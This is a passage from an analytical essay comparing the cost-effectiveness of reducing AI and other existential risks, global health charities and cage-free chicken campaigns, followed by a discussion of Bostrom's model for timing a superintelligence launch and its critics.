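Several of these steps are debatable. Ord's 10% for AI covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including some outcomes that most people would survive, so treating all of it as mass death may overstate the danger. But his 3% for pandemics excludes any that kill five billion people but let civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the worst of the AI risk may come after this decade, though someone who expects dangerous AI sooner would put more than a tenth of the century's risk in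 the next ten years.

They then propose a programme of work for the US government and itemise what it would cost over ten years:

| Part of the programme | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
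| A larger budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, and they allow for $400 billion. They expect the programme to lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To show why this is plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't. The programme has to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar. That is about one in eighteen of the catastrophes they expect. But the 0.1-point estimate is a judgement, and they do not derive it from the effects of each measure.

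To put a price on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower that risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one expected life. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the range:

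1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points, because at least five in nine people would die.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test because its benefits are worth $646 billion and it costs $400 billion. Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the life-years it saves, a share worth about $517 billion, so it passes without any weight on future generations. It passes even though the calculation charges the full cost at the start and counts no benefits until the end of the decade. The calculation also omits benefits to foreigners and every catastrophe that kills fewer than five billion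 people.

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. But a cut of 0.5 points means preventing over a quarter of the catastrophes they expect this decade, which is no longer a modest assumption.

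The evidence is much better for pandemics than for AI. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. This part of the programme would pay for itself even if no engineered pathogen ever threatened billions of people. AI has no comparable record, and Shulman and Thornley call their estimates of its risk the most speculative of the three.

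*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same approach to AI alone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He ran his model ten million times with different assumptions and no weight on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of the runs. In the US, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson, 2026). In a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

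Jones's percentages are probably too high. In his central case, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With GDP at $85,000 per person, that costs each person about $134,000 for a reduction worth $33,000 at his own value of life. The model seems to measure spending in decades of income and the value of a life in single years, which would make safety look ten times cheaper than it is. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points.

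### Why longtermists should not ask governments for more

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should want governments to follow this kind of cost-benefit analysis, even though longtermism would justify spending far more. They define a strong longtermist policy as one that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy would accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or maintain underground colonies, permanently cut off from the world, where residents train to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deny people cures for diseases.

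They call this democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it, because most citizens would withdraw their support. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. US agencies already use the method to assess major regulations.

They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting the compromise. The best ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety work, already pass the test, and each further measure would reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research halves the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If an observatory has already halved the second chance, the same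 research lowers the total risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Refuges are harder to justify this way, because they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments build them to the extent that citizens will pay for them on moral grounds. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year, which they think would build extensive refuges. In their view, longtermists could argue publicly for a higher figure, but should not push governments beyond what citizens will pay. Otherwise people may fear that longtermists would use the state to impose burdens on them, and may shut longtermists out of politics altogether.

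### From a government's budget to a donor's

A donor needs to know how many lives the same money would save worldwide. Shulman and Thornley do not calculate this, so the conversions below are not theirs. Lowering the risk of an event that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million expected lives. If the programme costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which saves 25 million expected lives at $16,000 each.

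GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, so the programme costs more per life saved than bed nets on both estimates. This is still true if the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, which lowers the programme's cost per life saved to $50,000 or $10,000.

The programme can pass a government's test and fail a donor's because the two have different alternatives. If only Americans are counted, it costs about $2.2 million per life saved on the lower estimate, well under the $7 million the government would pay to save a citizen on the roads. An impartial donor also counts foreigners, and so about 27 times as many lives, but she can save a life elsewhere for about $4,500, some 1,500 times less than the government's threshold.

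Benjamin Todd reached much the same conclusion in the discussion under Lifland's post. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. He thought the first point might cost only $10 billion, but that later ones would cost much more. He agreed with Shulman that the US government should spend more to protect its own citizens, but thought it was probably wrong to say that near-termists should donate to reduce existential risk.

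The averages of $80,000 and $16,000 are a poor guide to the cost-effectiveness of AI work by itself, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost and biological threats for about $300 billion. Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much of the reduction in risk would come from AI work. AI makes up 10 of the 18 points of risk that they take from Ord. If AI work produced the same share of a 0.1-point reduction, it would save about 2.8 million lives at $3,600 each, as cheap as GiveWell's best charities. If it produced only a tenth of the reduction, each life would cost $20,000. On the 0.5-point estimate, these costs per life fall to about $720 and $4,000.

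Shulman's earlier ratio of a thousand to one is far more favourable. It implies that about $2.2 billion could remove a hundredth of a one-in-six risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves some 13 million expected lives at about $165 each. His two analyses use similar values for an American life, so most of the gap between $165 and $80,000 comes from his assumptions about the cost of reducing the risk. A near-termist donor needs to know that cost to judge whether AI work beats bed nets, but neither analysis measures it.

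A donor might also do better by persuading governments to act than by paying for the work directly. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few would gain enough to campaign for it. Suppose $100 million of advocacy raised the chance that the US government would adopt their programme by one percentage point. On the 0.1-point estimate, that would save 50,000 expected lives, at $2,000 of the donor's money per life. The government would pay the $400 billion cost and forgo whatever else that money could have bought. The one-point figure is only an illustration, so the donor would need an estimate of the campaign's real effect before comparing it with bed nets.

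Nanda's argument was mainly about careers, and the comparison can come out differently for careers than for donations. One commenter suggested that someone who counts only the next few generations might do more good by earning money to give to ordinary near-term charities than by moving into AI safety. Someone replied that money does not readily turn into useful research, so a person who can do the research gives up a great deal by earning to give instead. The same person was willing to accept that their donations, as opposed to their work, should perhaps go to GiveWell's fund.

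## The case that animal welfare ranks first on near-term grounds

A donor who counts animals as well as people has a cheaper option than AI-risk work or bed nets, which is to improve conditions for farmed animals. People eat about 69 billion chickens a year and farm about 100 billion fish, according to MacAskill's figures in Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*. Many of these animals live in poor conditions, some of which charities have improved cheaply by pressing large food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 3,400 companies have now promised this. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) gives the campaigns much of the credit for raising the share of hens kept outside cages from 10% to 46% in the United States and from 42% to 64% in Europe.

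Charities spent a total of about $57 million on cage-free campaigns between 2005 and 2018. Coefficient Giving has promised $4.5 billion, about 80 times as much, for GiveWell's recommendations. *With the influx of new funding, don't hunt for new problems* argues that far more of the new philanthropic money should go to animals, because they account for most of the world's sentience and suffering. This argument doesn't depend on the distant future, since the hens who benefit will live and die within a couple of decades.

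### Costing a cage-free campaign

Most comparisons with global health start from Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, in which Saulius Šimčikas estimated the effect of the campaigns that charities won from 2005 to 2018. titotal (2024), in *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings*, rebuilt the rest of the calculation, which has four steps:

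1. **Hens per dollar.** The companies' promises covered a flock of 310 million hens. Šimčikas expected companies to keep 64% of the promises, and each change to last 15 years. Dividing by $57 million gives about 52 hen-years per dollar, close to the 54 in his full model. A hen lives about 1.3 years in the new system, so a dollar helps about 42 hens.
2. **Future campaigns.** The most willing companies have already made promises, so the next campaigns will probably achieve less. titotal takes off 40%, the middle of a range that Rethink Priorities guessed, which leaves 25.2 hens per dollar.
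3. **Suffering averted per hen.** The Welfare Footprint Project estimates how many hours hens spend in four grades of pain. A caged hen spends 323 hours distressed at having no nest, which the project classes as disabling pain, while a cage-free hen spends 16. Rethink Priorities treats a year of disabling pain as equal to 2 to 10 DALYs, so the 307 hours saved are worth 0.07 to 0.35 DALYs. Adding the other kinds of pain gives about 0.24 DALYs per hen.
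4. **Conversion to human terms.** Step 3 treats a hen's pain as if a human felt it. Rethink Priorities puts a chicken's welfare range at 0.332 of a human's, after allowing for the chance that chickens feel nothing at all.

**25.2 × 0.24 × 0.332 ≈ 2 human-equivalent DALYs per dollar**

That is about 2,000 DALYs per $1,000. titotal credits the Against Malaria Foundation with 20, so the campaign does about 100 times as much good. Campaigns for broilers (chickens raised for meat) come to 246 DALYs per $1,000, or about 12 times as much as the foundation. On these figures, keeping 12 or 13 hens out of cages is worth a year of healthy human life.

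AI-risk work would find this price very hard to match. If the average person has 45 years left, lowering the risk of extinction by a basis point saves 36 million years of life. A basis point would therefore have to cost about $18 million to match the cage-free campaign at 50 cents a DALY, or $1.8 billion to match bed nets at $50 a DALY. Benjamin Todd's hopeful guess of $10 billion for the first percentage point comes to $100 million per basis point. At that price, AI-risk work is far more cost-effective than bed nets, but the cage-free campaign is five or six times as cost-effective as AI-risk work.

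### What a chicken's welfare counts for

The result depends heavily on the welfare range of 0.332. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an animal can be in. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a chicken's range is a tenth as wide, from −5 to 5. If a cage-free system moves a hen from −2.5 to −1.25, she gains 1.25 points, which is a quarter of her possible suffering. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 points, so the move averts 0.025 DALYs a year. If a chicken can suffer more than it can enjoy, and its range runs from −9 to 1, removing a quarter of its possible suffering averts 0.045 DALYs a year.

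Nobody can measure how intensely an animal feels, so Rethink Priorities looked for indirect evidence. Its researchers asked what pleasure and pain evolved to do, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. They then searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits connected with those functions. As Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, explains, most of the weight falls on a model that adds up 48 behavioural traits and gives a wider range to species that have more of them. The researchers also adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and how likely it is to be sentient. Some of their results, as fractions of the human range, are:

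| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The estimates assume that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in any species. Rethink Priorities thinks dropping hedonism might cut the animals' figures by two-thirds, but not much more.

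Brobin objects that scientists have not studied many of the additive model's traits in many of the species. The model also scores a trait as present or absent, so a shrimp's social life can count for as much as a bonobo's. Brobin adds that a list of 5,000 narrow abilities would probably favour humans far more than a list of 48. Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with these criticisms, called the models toys and wrote that he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He defends the models as part of a broader argument that if only pleasure and pain matter, species probably don't differ much, and anyone who claims a large difference should have to justify it. A donor who doesn't accept that only pleasure and pain matter has little reason to accept 0.332.

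The main rival method weights welfare by neuron count. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, so a human's welfare would count about 390 times as much as a chicken's. Neuron counts are easy to compare and roughly match many people's intuitions. But Rethink Priorities found no reliable link between the number of neurons and the intensity of pain, even among humans. Intelligence might also dull suffering, since a person can tell herself that the pain will soon be over. The organisation would use neuron counts only as one measure among many.

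There are also positions in between. Vasco Grilo, who has published many of these comparisons on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested under Brobin's post that welfare ranges might be proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power. He found that an exponent of 0.188 closely reproduces the ranges in Fischer's later book, and he considers anything from 0 to 2 reasonable. Applying some of these exponents to titotal's example gives:

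| Exponent | Chicken's welfare range | DALYs per $1,000 | Price per basis point at which AI-risk work ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all species equal) | 1 | 6,000 | $6 million |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 2,000 | $18 million |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 300 | $120 million |
| 1 (neuron count) | 0.0026 | 15 | $2.3 billion |

With an exponent of 0.5, helping hens does roughly as much good as AI-risk work at Todd's price. With an exponent of 1, it does slightly less good than bed nets.

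Averaging over the rival methods gives different answers depending on whether human or chicken welfare is the unit. Suppose a chicken's welfare is equally likely to count for a third of a human's or for 1/390. If a human counts as 1, the chicken averages 0.17. If the chicken counts as 1, the human averages about 197, which makes the chicken worth only 0.005 of a human. Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem. Carl Shulman raised it in 2023 in the discussion under a comment by Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He thought Rethink Priorities had largely built its conclusion into its method by fixing the human value. Fischer replied that larger brains might also need pain to be less intense, because they have other ways to guide behaviour, and that no method should let an unlikely theory decide the answer just because it posits an enormous gap. Shulman still preferred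 farm animal work to Open Philanthropy's other near-term grants at the margin, because few others fund it.

### The published multiples

Even people who consider the same hens and assume the same welfare range have published very different multiples. An early comparison, *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are 10,000 times as effective*, estimated that the campaigns were either 11,600 or 39 times as effective as GiveWell's fund, depending on how one summarises a very wide distribution. By 2024, the published multiples included 1,500 from Grilo, 60 from Laura Duffy at Rethink Priorities and 35 from a Rethink Priorities website, and titotal tried to find out why they differed.

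Grilo's figure is high mainly because he gives severe pain more weight. Rethink Priorities' conversion implies that it takes about 15 minutes of excruciating pain to cancel out a day of healthy life, while Grilo thinks it takes less than a second. He also credits GiveWell's charities with averting about 10 DALYs per $1,000, half of titotal's figure. His later *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken* lowers the multiple to 462 for campaigns that free hens from conventional cages and 168 for broiler campaigns.

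titotal traced Duffy's lower figure to the length of a hen's laying life. She had assumed 1.6 years for caged hens and 1.2 for cage-free hens without changing the total hours of pain, so each year in a cage looked less bad. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that this was the more conservative choice, but he did not know whether she had made it deliberately. titotal thought the website's default inputs were simply wrong.

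Open Philanthropy's estimate was the lowest. Emily Oehlsen, who led its global health and wellbeing grants, wrote that the gap between its marginal animal and human grants was less than a factor of ten. She thought the next animal grant would do a fifth as much good as the average Šimčikas estimated, and Open Philanthropy gave animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did. She pointed out that a multiple of 1,000 values 0.85 years of better conditions for one chicken as highly as a year of human life.

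| Estimate | Multiple of GiveWell's charities | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo, by 2024 | 1,500 | Very heavy weight on severe pain |
| Grilo, later | 462 (cage-free), 168 (broilers) | Separate estimates for hens and broilers |
| titotal | 100 (cage-free), 12 (broilers) | Rethink Priorities' weights, corrected laying life |
| Duffy | 60 | Longer laying life for caged hens |
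| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | under 10 | Lower moral weights, weaker marginal grants |

More recent work has mostly updated the number of hens per dollar. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that the charity's campaigns from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens per dollar, though the charity has not released the data. This estimate leaves out how long the change lasts, so it can't be compared directly with titotal's 25. If each place in a barn stays cage-free for 15 years and a new hen fills it every 1.3 years, two places help about 23 hens.

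Outside evaluators get somewhat lower figures. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* estimates that the charity's work holding companies to their promises reaches about 11 hens per dollar, and Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory* gives a figure of about eight for a Spanish group. With titotal's other numbers, the two groups' work would be 44 and 32 times as good as bed nets. Šimčikas's later *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland* estimates that five programmes improve 32 years of animal life per dollar. The cost of reaching an animal is therefore much less disputed than the value of reaching it.

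### Whether hens are better off without cages

matthes (2026), in *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, disputes even the assumption that these campaigns help. In a field study on an American farm, more than twice as many hens died in the cage-free aviary as in the cages, often from disease, dehydration or other hens' pecking. A later meta-analysis of flocks in 16 countries concluded that the gap closes as farmers gain experience. But matthes went through its data and found that most of the relevant comparisons still showed more deaths in cage-free systems. The evidence for shrimp is thinner still, with only two small studies of electrical stunning in the main farmed species.

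Cynthia Schuck of the Welfare Footprint Institute replied that the egg industry had funded the field study, and that the farmer had decades of experience with cages but none with aviaries. Many of the other comparisons were also between new cage-free farms and well-established caged ones. She added that death rates are a poor measure of welfare, since a farm can keep a miserable animal alive, and hens on pasture die more often because of predators. Lewis Bollard of Coefficient Giving said that settling the mortality question would not change his mind much, because he relies more on the observation that animals like to move around and on experiments in which hens work hard to reach nests and perches.

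These replies make it likely that hens gain from leaving bare cages, but not that they gain as much as titotal's example assumes. Most of the gain comes from reducing disabling pain, including the pain caused by lacking a nest, and cages in the European Union must already contain nests, litter and perches. Grilo estimates that such cages deliver about 70% of the benefit of going cage-free, so a European campaign might achieve only the remaining 30%. The risk that the reform harms hens also lowers its expected benefit, though not drastically. A one-in-four chance that it hurts them as much as titotal thinks it helps them would halve the expected benefit, to 50 times that of bed nets. matthes has stopped donating to existing animal charities but wants more money to go to the cause, starting with research.

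### Donors who give animals little weight

Alexander objects that ordinary people would never weigh chickens against their families' lives. That objection is partly about people's partiality towards their own families, but it also reflects a judgement that animals matter much less than people. Surveys give conflicting evidence about how many people share that judgement.

Alexander once asked 50 of his Tumblr followers how much they valued various animals, and their answers closely followed the number of neurons in each animal's cortex. According to Rethink Priorities, a replication with 263 people cast doubt on this result. In a comment on titotal's post, Stijn Bruers described a Belgian survey in which most meat eaters' answers implied that a bird's suffering counts as much as a human's. Jeff Kaufman objected that the survey had asked how intense a bird's worst suffering is, not how much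 it matters. Bruers agreed that wording makes an enormous difference, since people might say that saving one human is worth saving a million birds, but that harming one human is only as bad as harming a few.

A donor can also decide on reflection that a given amount of human welfare matters more than the same amount of animal welfare. Rethink Priorities considers this view very hard to defend, but many people hold it. In titotal's example, human welfare must count 100 times as much for bed nets to match spending on hens. AI-risk work at Todd's price needs a factor of only five or six. Rejecting hedonism cuts the hens' figure to a third, and counting human welfare double is then enough to reach that factor. Ordinary donors could therefore reasonably put AI ahead of animals without counting future generations, but only if reducing the risk is about as cheap as Todd hoped.

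### Hens that have not hatched

Some near-termists set future generations aside because they hold a person-affecting view, which leaves out anyone whose existence depends on what we do. Applied strictly to animals, this view also leaves out most of the benefit of a cage-free campaign. The hens who benefit have not hatched when the donor gives, and they are different hens from the ones who would have hatched otherwise, because a farm that rebuilds its sheds buys different birds at different times. The new hens have better lives than the hens they replace, but no individual hen is better off than she would have been.

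Campaigns against eating meat do no better on this view, since they work by preventing animals from existing. The objection mostly doesn't apply to bed nets, because many of the children who will sleep under them are already alive. The same is true of AI-risk work if the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of people alive today.

But few people hold the view this strictly, because it implies that we have no reason to avoid creating a trillion people who would be tortured all their lives. Most who hold person-affecting views add an asymmetry, which says that we have no duty to create happy beings but that it is wrong to create miserable ones. The reason is that a being who exists only to suffer can complain of it, while nobody exists to complain of missing a happy life. If caged hens' lives are worse than nothing, replacing them with less miserable lives is an improvement. A donor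 with this view can therefore fund cage-free campaigns without accepting a duty to fill the future with happy people. If cage-free hens have good lives, though, she should count only the misery avoided, not the happiness created.

Someone who holds the strict view can still help animals already alive, for example by paying for veterinary care or for less painful slaughter of shrimp now in ponds. But the large multiples come from corporate campaigns, so they give her no reason to rank this direct help first. Near-termists who count everyone living in the next few decades don't have this problem.

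### If extinction ends factory farming

Human extinction would end factory farming, and a donor who counts farmed animals has to include this when she estimates how bad an AI catastrophe would be. How much it matters depends almost entirely on the animals' welfare ranges. If a broiler lives six weeks, 69 billion a year means about eight billion alive at any time. Suppose farmed animals are on average half as badly off as they could be, the level that Rethink Priorities uses for caged hens in an illustration. With a welfare range of 0.332, the broilers' suffering cancels out 1.3 billion years of healthy human life every year. If farmed fish live for a year and have a welfare range of 0.07, between the estimates for salmon and carp, they add another 3.5 billion. All humans together live about eight billion years of life each year, so these animals would offset about 60% of the value of human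 survival, and adding laying hens, pigs and shrimp could make that value negative. If neuron counts are the right measure of welfare range, the broilers offset only about a tenth of one percent.

The asymmetry makes the conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose someone believes that nothing is lost when happy people are never born, but that it is a great evil when miserable animals are born. As the people alive today die of other causes, that person has less and less to weigh against the animals' suffering.

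Longtermists reply that future people are unlikely to want the things we consider bad. This is less useful to a near-termist, because factory farming is still growing and may not end within the period she considers. Some donors who believe that animals' suffering outweighs all human welfare today still put AI risk first, because they expect a friendly AI to be good for animals too. Whether it would be depends on whose values the AI adopts, so some people now work on making AI go well for animals.

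Others reject the calculation itself. Shulman thinks the reasons to focus on helping humans do not come from impartial hedonism. On many moral views, killing someone wrongs her in a way that sparing other beings pain cannot make up for, and death deprives her of relationships and plans as well as pleasure. The calculation's factual assumptions can also be doubted, since some existential catastrophes would leave people alive and still farming, and an AI that took over might create suffering minds of its own. The argument also applies to bed nets, because the children they save will grow up to eat animals, though usually far fewer than people in rich countries do.

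A donor who accepts the whole calculation has good reason to spend nothing on preventing extinction. But the calculation gives her no reason to want a catastrophe, because under the same welfare ranges she can reduce the animals' suffering very cheaply, and without any human deaths, by funding corporate campaigns.

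## The case that people alive today gain from faster AI

The comparisons so far assume that people alive today have about 45 years left on average, and that an AI catastrophe would deprive its victims of those years. Nick Bostrom thinks the loss could be far greater, because a powerful AI that worked as intended might cure disease and reverse ageing. If so, people would also die for lack of such an AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical medical advances the rest of us will die within decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of existing people count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

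His earlier work relied on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay to new technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Counting only people alive today largely reverses that conclusion.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

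If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even if a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60, a risk of up to 33% would still be worth taking, or up to 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

In practice people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's main model weighs that benefit against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and shrinks continuously at a rate *r* as safety research advances. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

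**(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁**

The first term is the life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to:

**(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)**

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% reaches it in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes more than nine years. Some of Bostrom's results are:

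| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

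(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong noticed that Bostrom's formula gives the higher figure.) Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting achieves nothing.

However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths next year among eight billion people, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million, or about 0.8%. The rate is this low because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the same formula puts the launch threshold at about 6%. A risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year then justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be slightly shorter than 11 years because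 the death rate will rise as today's population ages. Existing people would still lose from an endless delay, but they have much less reason to hurry than Bostrom's table suggests.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then supposes that people value each year of life 3% less than the one before. On that assumption, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, this discount lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%.

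Better lives after the launch strengthen the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point. With the same discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would become.

He also allows for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. Using estimates from health economics, he chooses a curve on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. The table adds these changes one at a time:

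| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years also worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Even with all three changes, the best launch date in the last column leaves a 48% chance that everyone dies.

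These models assume that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom expects it to advance fastest just after developers have a superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. Safety research then speeds up sharply for about 16 months. The best plan is to pause for nine months before release. If people could also speed up development, it would be even better to build the system immediately and pause for 16 months, which brings the launch forward by about four and a half years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of progress, whose size and length he chose for illustration.

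Better medicine would strengthen the case for waiting longer. Bostrom thinks that if people expected a treatment within five years that would slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today would still be alive when it arrived. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, although it could change his conclusion more than many of the factors he models in detail.

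People also differ in how long they can wait. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and the poor have less to lose if the launch fails, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch. It favours a later one if someone who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom rejects that view. He thinks people hold it mainly because they are used to old age bringing illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might end.

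### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. It leaves out future generations. He says he would not defend its moral standpoint as the correct one, though that standpoint might be one caucus in a moral parliament. When a commenter took him to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, he replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy.

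He also points out that nobody can simply choose a launch date. A pause could move development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, making progress more explosive when development resumed. A pause could also turn into a permanent ban. He sees fewer of these dangers if the leading developer pauses to take extra precautions, but it can do so only until its competitors catch up.

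### Whose wishes the model counts

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom's paper ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and calls Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist".

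Häggström also doesn't accept the disclaimers as an excuse, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. Häggström fears that policymakers and AI executives will take the conclusions literally. There is already some reason to worry that readers will drop the caveats. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter that February, he gave it the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

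Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that a surgical patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas in Bostrom's analysis a planner decides for everyone by adding up years of life. He said people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that a patient still benefits from knowing the odds, whoever makes the final decision. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but thought that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out.

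That reply does not cover the wish for humanity to continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that existing people care about the future of humanity, so an analysis that ignores it does not capture what matters to them. Another commenter doubted that this concern is strong. He cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not find it uniquely bad.

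But even a modest concern for the future would change the result. One commenter reran Bostrom's model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%. The assumption delayed the launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

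### Who would live for 1,400 years

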